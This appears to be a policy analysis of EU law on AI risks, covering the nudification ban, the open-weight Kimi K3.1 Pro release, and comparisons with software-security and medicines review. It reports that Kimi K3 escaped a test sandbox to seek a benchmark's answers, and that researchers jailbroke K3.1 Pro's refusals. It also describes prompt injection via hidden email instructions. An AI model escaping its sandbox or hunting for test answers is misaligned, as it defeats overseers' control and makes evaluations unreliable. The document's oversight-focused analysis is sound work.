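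Since 2 December 2026, the final text of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two cases:

- the system's purpose is to make such material;
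- the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case covers general chatbots like Grok. The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system, but only if their purpose is to make such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Most of the X users who typed the requests would therefore fall outside the ban, and only other laws, such as criminal law, could apply to them.

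The preamble lists safeguards a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report images. Under the preamble, these are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. X's paywall of 8 January would probably not have met that standard.

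Providers must also "correct observed or reported misuse", which the preamble extends to ways around the safeguards. For this one kind of harm, the Act now explicitly requires providers to respond when someone discloses a new jailbreak. Article 55 contains no such explicit duty. The provider has to fix the problem but need not reassess the model's other risks, and the law sets no deadline for the fix.

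The ban covers only some of the kinds of images involved in the scandal that led to it. For adults, the preamble excludes realistic images that are only partly nude and reveal no intimate parts, so the ban does not cover an ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini, made without her consent. Such pictures were a large part of what users asked Grok for, though no published figure shows how large. Some of the ban's limits were deliberate. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, welcomed a ban but wanted lawmakers to design it carefully so that it would not catch legitimate uses. The final text allows, for example, medical images and clothes try-on apps that expose no intimate parts.

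Testers also face legal risk, because checking whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material can mean producing some. According to the preamble, red-teaming to check compliance with the ban may be lawful, but only where national law provides a defence for it. An independent researcher in a member state without that defence could therefore commit an offence by documenting the flaw.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The 7 per cent cap is more than twice the 3 per cent cap for model providers that neglect systemic risks. The AI Office enforces the ban against Grok because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot. National authorities handle most independent nudification apps.

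It is too early to judge the ban's results. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

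### Complementary laws, or a gap?

One view is that the EU's laws worked together much as they should. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* notes that the DSA can deal with an AI tool inside a large platform, such as Grok, but not with an independent nudification app. A ban in the AI Act can cover both. The DSA suited the problem specific to X, where Grok published the images to a huge audience. The Omnibus also coordinates the two laws by making the DSA's risk assessment the "first point of entry" for AI systems inside very large platforms and by allowing the officials who enforce the DSA to ask the AI Office for its opinion.

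Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that there "was perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes, and that the Omnibus was an opportunity to address that gap. Until then, EU law had dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency.

Vergnolle doubts that new provisions were the best answer when the Commission had yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously. This doubt has some support, since the EU negotiated, adopted and began to apply a new prohibition in less time than the Commission has so far spent investigating X. But stricter enforcement of the DSA would still not have covered the independent apps, so the ban adds something even if Vergnolle is right about X.

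The view that the Act leaves a gap is more convincing for general-purpose models. Public evidence of harm led to an investigation of the platform and then to a new prohibition, but to no known reassessment of the model. A reassessment would have examined why Grok complied so readily, whether xAI's tests before release had covered such requests, and whether the model would do the same in other companies' products. The DSA investigation may resolve some of these questions for X, but a platform's risk report is unlikely to explain how a model was trained.

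The AI Office could ask xAI these questions now that it has its powers. It may have to start largely from scratch because, under the preamble to the Omnibus, the Commission can use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees.

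## Kimi K3.1 Pro: reviewing a model whose weights are public

X could restrict Grok within days because Grok ran on servers that X and xAI controlled. A developer gives up that control when it publishes its model's weights, the learned parameters that anyone can then download and run. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the model's weights on the Hugging Face platform on 4 November 2026. If someone now finds a flaw in the model, Moonshot can reassess the model but can't change the copies on other people's machines.

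### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training. As post-training increased, the model got steadily better at exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

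Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
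|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

Developers rarely publish a comparison like this of a model with and without the removal. The removal had a real effect, as the released model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

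An attacker could also make up some of the difference by trying more often. If every attempt at every task were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 81 per cent within three attempts would mean about 42 per cent per attempt and about 94 per cent within five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they cost an attacker little.

### What outside testers found

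The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test closer to a real attack, in which models try to break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5, which dates from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is no real difference with so few attempts. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version of the network, where Mythos 5 only came close. Each successful attack cost about $42.

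The networks had no human defenders, and AISI warns that the results do not necessarily show that K3.1 Pro could compromise a well-defended network. However, many real networks are not well defended.

Moonshot's principle is not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI's tests suggest that it kept to this, since two newer OpenAI models have completed the hardest network, while K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did not. But a release can add risk without extending the frontier. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, and nobody can do that for a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro. AISI estimated in July that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A developer that promises only to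 stay behind the frontier could therefore release almost any capability after waiting about half a year.

### How durable are the safeguards?

Moonshot also trained K3.1 Pro to refuse harmful requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested these refusals for the research organisation FAR.AI and published the results in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), five days after the weights came out. The model helped with 0.3 per cent of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Once the researchers bypassed its safeguards, it helped with up to 99.4 per cent.

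AISI did not need to bypass any safeguards, because K3.1 Pro refused none of its cyber tasks. This seems to conflict with the 0.3 per cent figure, but the model may refuse openly malicious requests and treat a technical task on a test network as ordinary work. Its predecessor, K3, also attempted offensive cyber work despite its safeguards, according to TechInformed.

Removing training data should protect a model for longer than training it to refuse, since it leaves less ability for a jailbreak to unlock. Someone would have to retrain a very large model on suitable data to restore the missing ability. There seems to be no published test of how hard that would be for K3.1 Pro, and few attackers would make the effort to gain 9.5 points.

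### Is K3.1 Pro in the stricter tier?

K3.1 Pro's place in the stricter tier depends first on its training compute, which Moonshot does not seem to have published. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese news site IT Home. Putting the active parameters into the approximation from the first section gives the number of training tokens at which the model would reach the threshold:

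10^25 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

Moonshot trained its earlier and smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, just short of the 16 trillion. K3.1 Pro has very probably passed the threshold, especially if the extra training after the main run is counted. If it has not, the Commission could still designate it, and AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 would be useful evidence.

### The open-source exemption

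The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from part of the paperwork. To qualify under Article 53(2), the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines add that the provider may not make money from the model, for example by selling support that the model needs to work. The licence may contain proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

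A provider that meets these conditions does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not need a representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk. Lawmakers granted the exemption because they considered an openly released model already transparent. That may justify asking for fewer documents, but publishing a model's weights does not assess or reduce its risks, and it makes some of them harder to control. The European Commission's FAQ confirms that providers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and ensure that the models are safe and secure.

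K3 would probably fail the licence test in any case. Under Moonshot AI's licence, a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The guidelines list separate commercial licences for specific uses among the terms that disqualify a model. If K3.1 Pro has the same terms, Moonshot needs an EU representative even for a model in the ordinary tier.

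Moonshot has not signed the Code, and there is no public indication that it has appointed a representative or notified the Commission. It could have done both without announcing them, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of a breach. The duties fall on Moonshot, not Hugging Face, because under the guidelines a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider. The August 2027 deadline for older models does not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

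### What each remedy can do

Moonshot's previous model shows how a flaw can come to light too late. In early August 2026, K3 got out of a test environment in the UK through a configuration error and reached the internet, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). It was looking for a benchmark's answers, Constantin reports, and it did no direct harm. K3's weights were already public. The usual remedies work very differently for such a model:

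| Remedy | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The provider updates its own copy, and every user gets the fix | The provider publishes a new version, and each operator chooses whether to install it |
| Access limits | The provider can vet customers and block accounts | The provider can restrict new downloads but not existing copies |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops offering the model | The provider removes its own files, but other people's copies can stay online |
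| Recall | The provider switches the model off | The provider can ask people to delete their copies but can't check that they do |

A patch for downloaded weights protects operators who install it, but someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the vulnerable version or retrain a patched one to remove the new safeguard. That retraining would normally take far too little compute to make the person a provider under the Commission's one-third rule, so the provider's duties would stay with Moonshot, which has no control over the altered copy.

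The Commission can require Moonshot to withdraw or recall the model under Article 93. Such an order would have a practical effect on Moonshot's own apps and API in the EU, but its main effect on the weights would be to stop official downloads. K3's licence lets anyone redistribute the files, so people who already have them could lawfully go on sharing them.

The size of the model gives Moonshot a little more control than the table suggests. 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard 16-bit format and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, which is too large for ordinary consumer machines, so many people will use K3.1 Pro through a hosting company. If the K3 terms apply, the larger hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, which Moonshot could use to make them install safety updates or stop serving a faulty version. The clause requiring this agreement would therefore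 make a partial recall possible, although it probably also disqualifies K3 from the open-source exemption. The recall would not affect small hosts or companies that use the model internally, and criminals who rent servers are unlikely to follow the licence.

### What open weights make easier

Open weights make some parts of a review easier. Anyone with the hardware can test K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's permission. They can also be sure which version they are testing, because their copy stays the same even if Moonshot changes its hosted service. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders could not confirm a model's version for any of the nine developers they studied.

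Operators can also repair the model themselves. If a company finds that its copy leaks personal data, it can add a filter or retrain the model the same day, without waiting for Moonshot. AISI also lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research as benefits of open models. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention.

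A self-hosted model also suits incident responders, who have to analyse real attack code and stolen credentials. A hosted model's filters may block this work, and a company may not want to send such material to anyone else during an attack.

These are substantial benefits, but local repair only helps with flaws that harm the people running the model. A hospital can fix its own copy of K3.1 Pro and still be attacked by someone running another copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's description of open models' cyber abilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk", which is hard to dispute when it comes to misuse.

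### Assessing the model before release

A provider of open weights therefore has to do most of its work against misuse before it publishes them. It should test the model as an attacker might use it, with the safeguards bypassed and some further training. For K3.1 Pro, the 99.4 per cent is a better guide to the risk than the 0.3 per cent. The provider also can't justify the release by promising to watch for suspicious accounts, because people can run downloaded copies without an account. And it needs a wider safety margin than a hosted service does, since attackers will find better methods over the years and it won't be able to tighten the filters in response.

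Moonshot could point out that DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same test, so K3.1 Pro gives attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, open models keep getting more capable and no developer ever has to justify the total increase.

The most practical improvement would be a longer gap between the hosted release and the release of the weights. Outsiders can test the hosted version while the developer can still change it. British and American government testers did this with K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, days before the weights. The agencies judged that K3, if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network, was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise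 systems" (quoted in TechInformed). They had no power to delay the release of the weights, and Moonshot went ahead with it.

The gap for K3.1 Pro was 12 days, or eight business days. The Code's usual minimum for evaluations is 20 business days, and a gap that long would have lasted until 20 November. FAR.AI published its results on 9 November. If it could have found the same weakness in the hosted version, Moonshot would have had time to retrain the model or postpone the release. AISI's results of 8 December would still have come too late, so 20 business days looks like a minimum for the most demanding tests too.

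The Act does not require such a gap. For a signatory, publishing the weights of a model it already sells as a service would very likely be a material change in how people use the model, and Measure 7.6 would require a new full assessment first. Moonshot has made no such commitment and has only the general duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office could issue guidance that this duty includes a new assessment, with time for outside testing, before a provider publishes a model's weights.

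## Software security and medicines: laws under which new findings reopen a decision

Moonshot's duty to reassess K3.1 Pro has no fixed deadline, and no authority has to decide whether the model may stay available. EU law is more specific about some other products. Since 11 September 2026, companies have had 24 hours to report attacks that exploit flaws in their software. When a medicine may be causing serious harm, the EU can restrict it before working out whether the restriction is necessary.

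### Reporting an attack within 24 hours

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's general law on the security of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties cover products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). The AI Act, by contrast, gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply.

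Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a manufacturer has to report two kinds of event:

- **an actively exploited vulnerability**, meaning that there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission;
- **a severe incident**, meaning one that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could let malicious code run in the product or on a user's network.

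A single attack is enough to trigger the first reporting duty. The second can apply even if nobody outside the company has been harmed. For example, if an attacker gets malicious code into a company's update channel, the company must report it even if no customer has installed the update yet.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting sets out three stages:

| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
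|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

The early warning requires very little information, so a company can send it before it understands the attack. Suppose the maker of an AI assistant app learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are hiding instructions in emails to make the app forward users' messages. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the company releases a fix ten days after learning of the attack, the final report is due on day 24. The Code of Practice allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

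The company files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was live by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the company takes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the company sells the product. The team can delay this in exceptional cases, for instance if a fix is coming shortly and wider sharing would be riskier than waiting.

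The company must also tell affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the CSIRT can tell them. Filing a report does not in itself increase the company's liability (provision reproduced in Springlex, 2024), so the company has one less reason not to report.

As with the Code, a lot depends on when a company counts as "aware". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to decide in advance who makes that judgement, because the time limit can start with a customer complaint or a media report. Companies do not have to search their old products for attacks.

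ENISA does not appear to have published figures from the platform's first three months, so it is too early to say whether companies meet the deadlines. The Omnibus that amended the AI Act did not change the deadlines. A separate Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would create a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, but it does not appear to have changed the deadlines either.

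### Flaws that nobody has exploited

The CRA's duty to report does not cover a flaw that a researcher finds in good faith. In the invented example, where a researcher emails a company a jailbreak, the company would therefore not have to report it under the CRA, but it would probably have to carry out a new risk assessment under the Code.

From December 2027, however, the CRA will require manufacturers to record such a flaw, update their cybersecurity risk assessment where applicable, and provide security updates without delay and free of charge. These duties apply throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. If the product no longer meets the CRA's security requirements, the manufacturer must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. Under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, manufacturers should also regularly review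 whether newly discovered vulnerabilities mean their tests need updating, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The duty to report attacks continues after the support period ends.

The CRA also settles whether a company can repair a flaw before it finishes a new assessment, a question the Code leaves to interpretation. A security update that only lowers the risk does not normally count as a "substantial modification", so the manufacturer can release it without a new conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements). Addleshaw Goddard notes an exception for updates that introduce new risks, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach.

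Anyone may report a vulnerability or a near miss to a CSIRT or to ENISA. If the report concerns an active attack, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer. Researchers can therefore take a report to an official body if a software company ignores it, but they have no equivalent body for flaws in general-purpose models. Legal protection for researchers is weaker, since the CRA only encourages member states not to prosecute them.

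### Which AI products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

Under the Commission's non-binding guidance, the CRA covers software that users obtain and run themselves. It does not cover software that runs remotely and users merely access, unless that software supports a product's functions.

The CRA generally does not apply to ChatGPT when someone uses it only in a browser. OpenAI's phone app, however, is a product, and the service behind it is very probably part of that product, because OpenAI develops the service and the app cannot produce answers without it. The CRA could therefore cover the same model on the same servers for one customer but not for another.

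Many companies build someone else's model into their own products. The law firm CMS sees little legal difference between doing so through a commercial interface and doing so with an open-source model. That seems right for the product as a whole, since the maker of a smart speaker has to report attacks on the speaker either way, but it is less clearly right for the model. A copy installed in the speaker is a component, and the maker has to handle its vulnerabilities and report them to whoever maintains it. A model on another company's servers is normally outside the CRA, because the speaker's maker did not design it and is not responsible for it.

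It is harder to say whether the CRA covers a bare model. A model that people can reach only through a programming interface is generally not covered. If they can download it, the answer depends on whether weights are software, which the CRA defines as something that "consists of computer code". According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide, this definition covers both machine code and source code. Weights are a long list of numbers that need separate code to run. A lawyer could argue either way, and no court seems to have ruled on the question. The CRA does not cover open-source software that its maker does not monetise, though Moonshot would struggle to rely on this exception if K3.1 Pro has the same commercial licence as K3. These difficulties do not arise under the AI Act because it covers models whether or not they connect to anything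 (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

Even when the CRA covers an AI product, some jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities in the CRA's sense. Criminals who use hidden instructions clearly exploit a flaw in other people's systems without permission. But someone who talks a chatbot on their own phone into explaining how to make a pathogen has not broken into anyone's system, and the danger is to people who may never have used the app. The CRA mainly addresses attacks on a product and its users, so it would cover relatively little of what the Code means by biological or manipulation risk.

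A high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's security requirements, and whose declaration of conformity shows this, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 15 as concerned more with how well a finished system resists manipulation than with theft of the model inside it. Companies will get little technical help with the CRA's requirements, because the product standards in preparation cover browsers, routers and about 24 other categories but not AI agents or software based on language models, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The CRA has no similar provision for Article 55, so a provider cannot use CRA compliance to show that it has met its cybersecurity duty for a model with systemic risk.

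### Security certificates

The CRA requires companies to report and fix vulnerabilities, but in most cases no authority approved the product, so there is no approval to reconsider. Under the EU's Common Criteria-based certification scheme (EUCC), a certification body does approve the product, by issuing a certificate that usually lasts up to five years. Common Criteria is an international method for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and chips. EUCC certification is voluntary, though the CRA allows the Commission to make certification compulsory for some critical products.

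When a certificate holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must analyse the impact. If the flaw is likely to affect the product's conformity with its certificate, the holder must send the certification body a report on how serious the flaw is and whether it can be fixed. The certification body then reviews the certificate. It can suspend the certificate, initially for up to 42 days, while the holder works on a repair. After the review, it confirms the certificate, withdraws it, or replaces it with a new one that may cover less.

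The impact analysis has a more precise test than the Code's "materially undermined". A certificate states how capable an attacker the product should withstand. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access to the product and equipment it needs. If a researcher took six months in a specialised laboratory to extract a secret key from a bank card, the attack may be beyond what the certificate covers, and the certificate can stand, but not if a student can repeat the attack in an afternoon with cheap tools. A provider could describe jailbreaks in the same way in its Model Report, which would give the AI Office a firmer basis for checking the provider's judgement.

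### How a medicine comes under review

A company needs an authorisation before it can sell a medicine in the EU, and regulators expect to learn more about it afterwards. Trials usually involve a few thousand people, so they can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000 patients.

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, which go into a European database called EudraVigilance. Companies have 15 days to send in serious cases. Nobody has to prove that the medicine was the cause. Regulators and companies search the database for signals, meaning information about a possible side effect that calls for further investigation. One common tool is the reporting odds ratio, which compares how often a side effect turns up in reports about one medicine and in reports about all the others. In an invented example, 20 of 200 reports on a new vaccine mention inflammation of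 the brain, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports on other products:

(20 / 180) / (1,000 / 99,000) = 11

The odds are 11 times as high for the new vaccine. This is a reason to look more closely, but it proves very little by itself, because newspaper coverage can prompt doctors to report more cases and the people who received the vaccine may have been older or sicker than average.

The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses confirmed signals. It can close the matter, ask the company for more data or recommend a new warning. If the concern is more serious, the Commission or a member state can start a formal review, called a referral. In an urgent referral, PRAC must make a recommendation within 60 days of receiving the information. For medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, the EMA's main committee for human medicines then gives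 an opinion, and the Commission takes a binding decision to maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation. The Commission can also impose provisional measures, and must then reach a final decision within six months.

### The review of Ixchiq

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. The French company Valneva developed it, and the Commission authorised it for adults in mid-2024. In spring 2025, France used it against a large outbreak on the island of La Réunion. At the end of April, after reports of serious reactions, the French authorities stopped offering it there to people aged 65 and over.

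The EMA announced an EU review of a vaccine on 7 May 2025. By then there had been 17 reports worldwide of serious adverse events in people aged 62 to 89, two of whom had died. Many of the patients had other illnesses, and the EMA did not yet know whether the vaccine was responsible. The trials had mostly involved people under 65. The EMA's committee advised against giving the vaccine to anyone aged 65 or over while it investigated.

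American regulators estimated that about 80,000 doses had been distributed worldwide, which gives one serious report for roughly every 4,700 doses. They had to act without knowing the true rate among older people, which could have been much higher because some of the doses were still unused and many of the others had gone to younger people.

On 11 July, 65 days after the announcement, PRAC recommended lifting the age restriction. It concluded that serious side effects had mainly affected older people and people with several underlying conditions, but that the vaccine produces antibodies well and older people are also at greater risk from the disease. It said doctors should use the vaccine, at any age, only when the risk of infection is significant and after weighing the benefits and risks for the individual. The EMA's main committee endorsed the recommendation later in July.

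Regulators elsewhere came to a different conclusion. The US Food and Drug Administration suspended its licence for the vaccine on 22 August. Each authority had to reach a decision and defend it publicly, although a formal review does not guarantee that the decision is right.

### Five points of comparison

| | Model with systemic risk (AI Act and Code) | Software (CRA) | Certified product (EUCC) | Medicine |
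|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has failed | Evidence of a malicious attack, or a severe incident | A vulnerability likely to affect conformity with the certificate | A safety concern that may change the balance of benefits and risks |
| Who decides that it is met | The provider, unless the Commission investigates | The manufacturer | The certificate holder, then the certification body | The Commission or a member state |
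| Deadline | A "reasonable" time for the new assessment | 24 hours, 72 hours and a final report | Prompt analysis, with a limited period of suspension | 60 days for PRAC in the urgent procedure; six months from provisional measures to a final decision |
| Interim measures | The provider's own, or a Commission restriction in serious cases | The manufacturer's own fix and a warning to users | Suspension of the certificate | Temporary restriction or suspension |
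| Formal closure | An updated Model Report, which nobody has to approve | A final report, with no decision on the product | A confirmed, replaced or withdrawn certificate | A binding decision on the authorisation |

The AI Act is closest to the CRA, since under both laws the company assesses its own case and nobody has to approve the outcome. But the CRA's test of whether a criminal has exploited a flaw is mostly a question of fact, which a company can answer sooner than whether its whole justification still holds. The CRA also requires notice before analysis, while a signatory of the Code that learns of a jailbreak does the analysis first.

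The Ixchiq review took about nine weeks, only slightly longer than the eight weeks in the invented example of a jailbreak. The main difference is that the EMA restricted the vaccine for the group at risk on the first day, before anyone had established the cause, and lifted the restriction once the evidence justified it. In the jailbreak example, the provider decides whether to impose any restriction in the meantime, unless the Commission learns of the problem and steps in.

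### How far the comparison holds

Software engineers can often trace a flaw to particular lines of code, change them, and check that the attack no longer works. A weakness in an AI model is usually spread across billions of parameters, and a repair makes the attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. The CRA's final deadline is therefore hard to apply to models, because it runs from the day a corrective or mitigating measure is available, and a filter that cuts an attack's success rate from 60 to 3 per cent may or may not count as one.

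Testing can't fully establish that a repair has worked. If a provider tries 500 harmful prompts after a repair and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (3 / 500, at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about six times. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same kind of prompt as the testers, when they have good reason to use other kinds.

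Medicines regulation is a better guide than software security for reviewing AI models, because medicines regulators also rarely have certainty. They accept some remaining risk for a defined group of patients, attach conditions and keep monitoring reports of suspected side effects. A reassessment of a model could end similarly, with a stated success rate, limits on who can use certain functions, and a date for the next test. Further training can bring back an old weakness, so the provider would also need to repeat the test after each substantial update.

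A weakness in one company's model often turns up in others, because developers use similar methods and data. Medicines regulators address the equivalent problem by reviewing related products together. In 2022, after safety concerns about the drug Xeljanz, the EMA reviewed five drugs of the same class used for inflammatory disorders. The CRA requires manufacturers to tell whoever maintains a faulty component, which works when two products contain the same code. But two competing models can share a weakness without sharing any component, in which case there is no maintainer to tell. The Code treats an incident with a similar model as a possible reason for a new assessment, but a provider can act on this only if it hears about the incident.

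Harm from a model is also harder to trace than harm from a medicine. A patient who reacts badly to a vaccine will probably see a doctor, who will know which vaccine it was. The victim of a cyberattack usually has no idea whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one. Reports from the public would therefore reveal much less about models than about medicines. Most of the evidence would have to come from the providers' logs and from people who test the models deliberately.

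## Proposals for reporting and reviewing flaws before they cause harm

People who test AI models for flaws often don't know where to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and others, 2025) called for a robust way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and presented a prototype of a common one. Like the earlier paper, it defines a flaw broadly, as any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This includes both vulnerabilities and failure modes, whether or not they have harmed anyone.

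The 12 systems have little in common. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53. Only three systems accept anonymous reports. Many of the researchers the team consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. On most forms, testers identify the model only by name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the tester used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Testers can't always supply the version, because only five of nine developers offer one that stays fixed, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

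Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make the same complaint from the testers' side in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which bypassed Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### What companies' own programmes accept

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report bugs, often for a reward. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies do this. They found that 36 per cent had no public reporting channel and only 18 per cent mentioned AI-specific flaws. The policies that did mention them treated different kinds of flaw very differently:

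| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason makes sense for protecting customers' accounts, but not for biological or cyber risk, where the person in the session is the attacker and the victims are elsewhere.

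The largest developers have since widened their programmes somewhat. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems that don't count as security bugs, such as a web page that hijacks a user's agent. The bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological ones. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, but only if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. Testers must apply to join. Anyone can report a universal jailbreak through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, but this too is limited to biological threats.

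These programmes therefore cover part of one of the Code's four specified risks fairly well. A researcher who finds that a model manipulates users or evades attempts to shut it down would need a case-by-case exception.

### What the Code offers outside researchers

The free access that signatories give independent evaluators under Measure 3.5 includes the model's written reasoning, where available. Signatories must publish criteria for choosing the evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, a signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who:

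- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
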